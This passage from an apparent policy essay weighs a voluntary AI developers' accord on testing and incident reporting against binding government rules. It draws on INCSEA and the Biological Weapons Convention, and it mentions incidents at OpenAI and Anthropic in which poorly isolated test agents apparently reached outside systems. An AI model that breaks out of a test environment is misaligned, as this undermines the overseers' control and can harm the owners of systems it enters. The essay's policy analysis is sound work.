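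His argument depends on each side being able to tell how fast the other is going. Wasil and colleagues note that Washington and Moscow monitored missile limits mainly by satellite. Satellites cannot measure how quickly an AI model is improving. A company that secretly broke a speed limit could gain a lead over its rivals, while one that secretly ran a badly isolated test would save only a little time and money. Cheating on rules of conduct is therefore less tempting, though it may be just as hard to detect.

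Political reactions have differed too. On 14 September President Trump mocked the push by Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and called fears of human extinction "a hoax". Two weeks later he hosted the signing of an accord on audits and internal controls. Companies that want both rules of conduct and a slowdown would therefore do better to negotiate them separately, because the legal and political objections to slowing down could also block a simple promise to keep test agents off the internet.

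### Companies acting alone, or governments

The best evidence for a developers' accord is Anthropic's response in the ten days after OpenAI's disclosure. Two days after the disclosure, Anthropic began its own review and stopped its cybersecurity tests, and on 30 July it published its three cases. It didn't need a regulator to start this, and few regulators could have moved so quickly. Its engineers understood what had gone wrong at OpenAI and knew where to look for similar mistakes in their own records. By comparison, the American and Chinese governments took four months to go from agreeing on a dialogue to agreeing on a channel for AI incidents.

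An accord could be useful even if the companies already respond this well. Anthropic could only encourage other developers to carry out similar reviews, and any of them could ignore the request. An accord could require every member to carry out such a review after a serious incident. It could also bring the same engineers together regularly, so that someone who promised in March to fix a problem would have to say in September whether it was fixed.

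One argument for involving governments is that developers can hide most accidents, and the developer with the worst accident has the strongest reason to do so. Wasil and colleagues blame a similar reliance on self-reporting for the Biological Weapons Convention's failure to detect the secret Soviet programme, which only defectors revealed. A government can require a company to hand over its records and punish it for lying. It can also apply the rules to companies that never agreed to them and act for victims who do not know that anyone has broken into their systems.

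INCSEA's history supports this argument, because the fear of breaching a binding agreement helped keep the 1980 review on schedule. A company would have no comparable obligation to attend an awkward meeting. Involving governments would not fully solve the problem, however. The United States rejected a plan to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention because it might have exposed companies' proprietary information, and American politicians may be just as protective of AI developers.

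The companies could reasonably start by writing rules on testing and reporting, because they understand the accidents best and such rules would not require them to slow down. They would need legislation to deal with a member that conceals a break-in or a developer that refuses to join. The delegations that drafted INCSEA also wrote rules, but their governments then made those rules binding. The White House has asked the AI companies to agree on standards first, without promising to make them legally binding.
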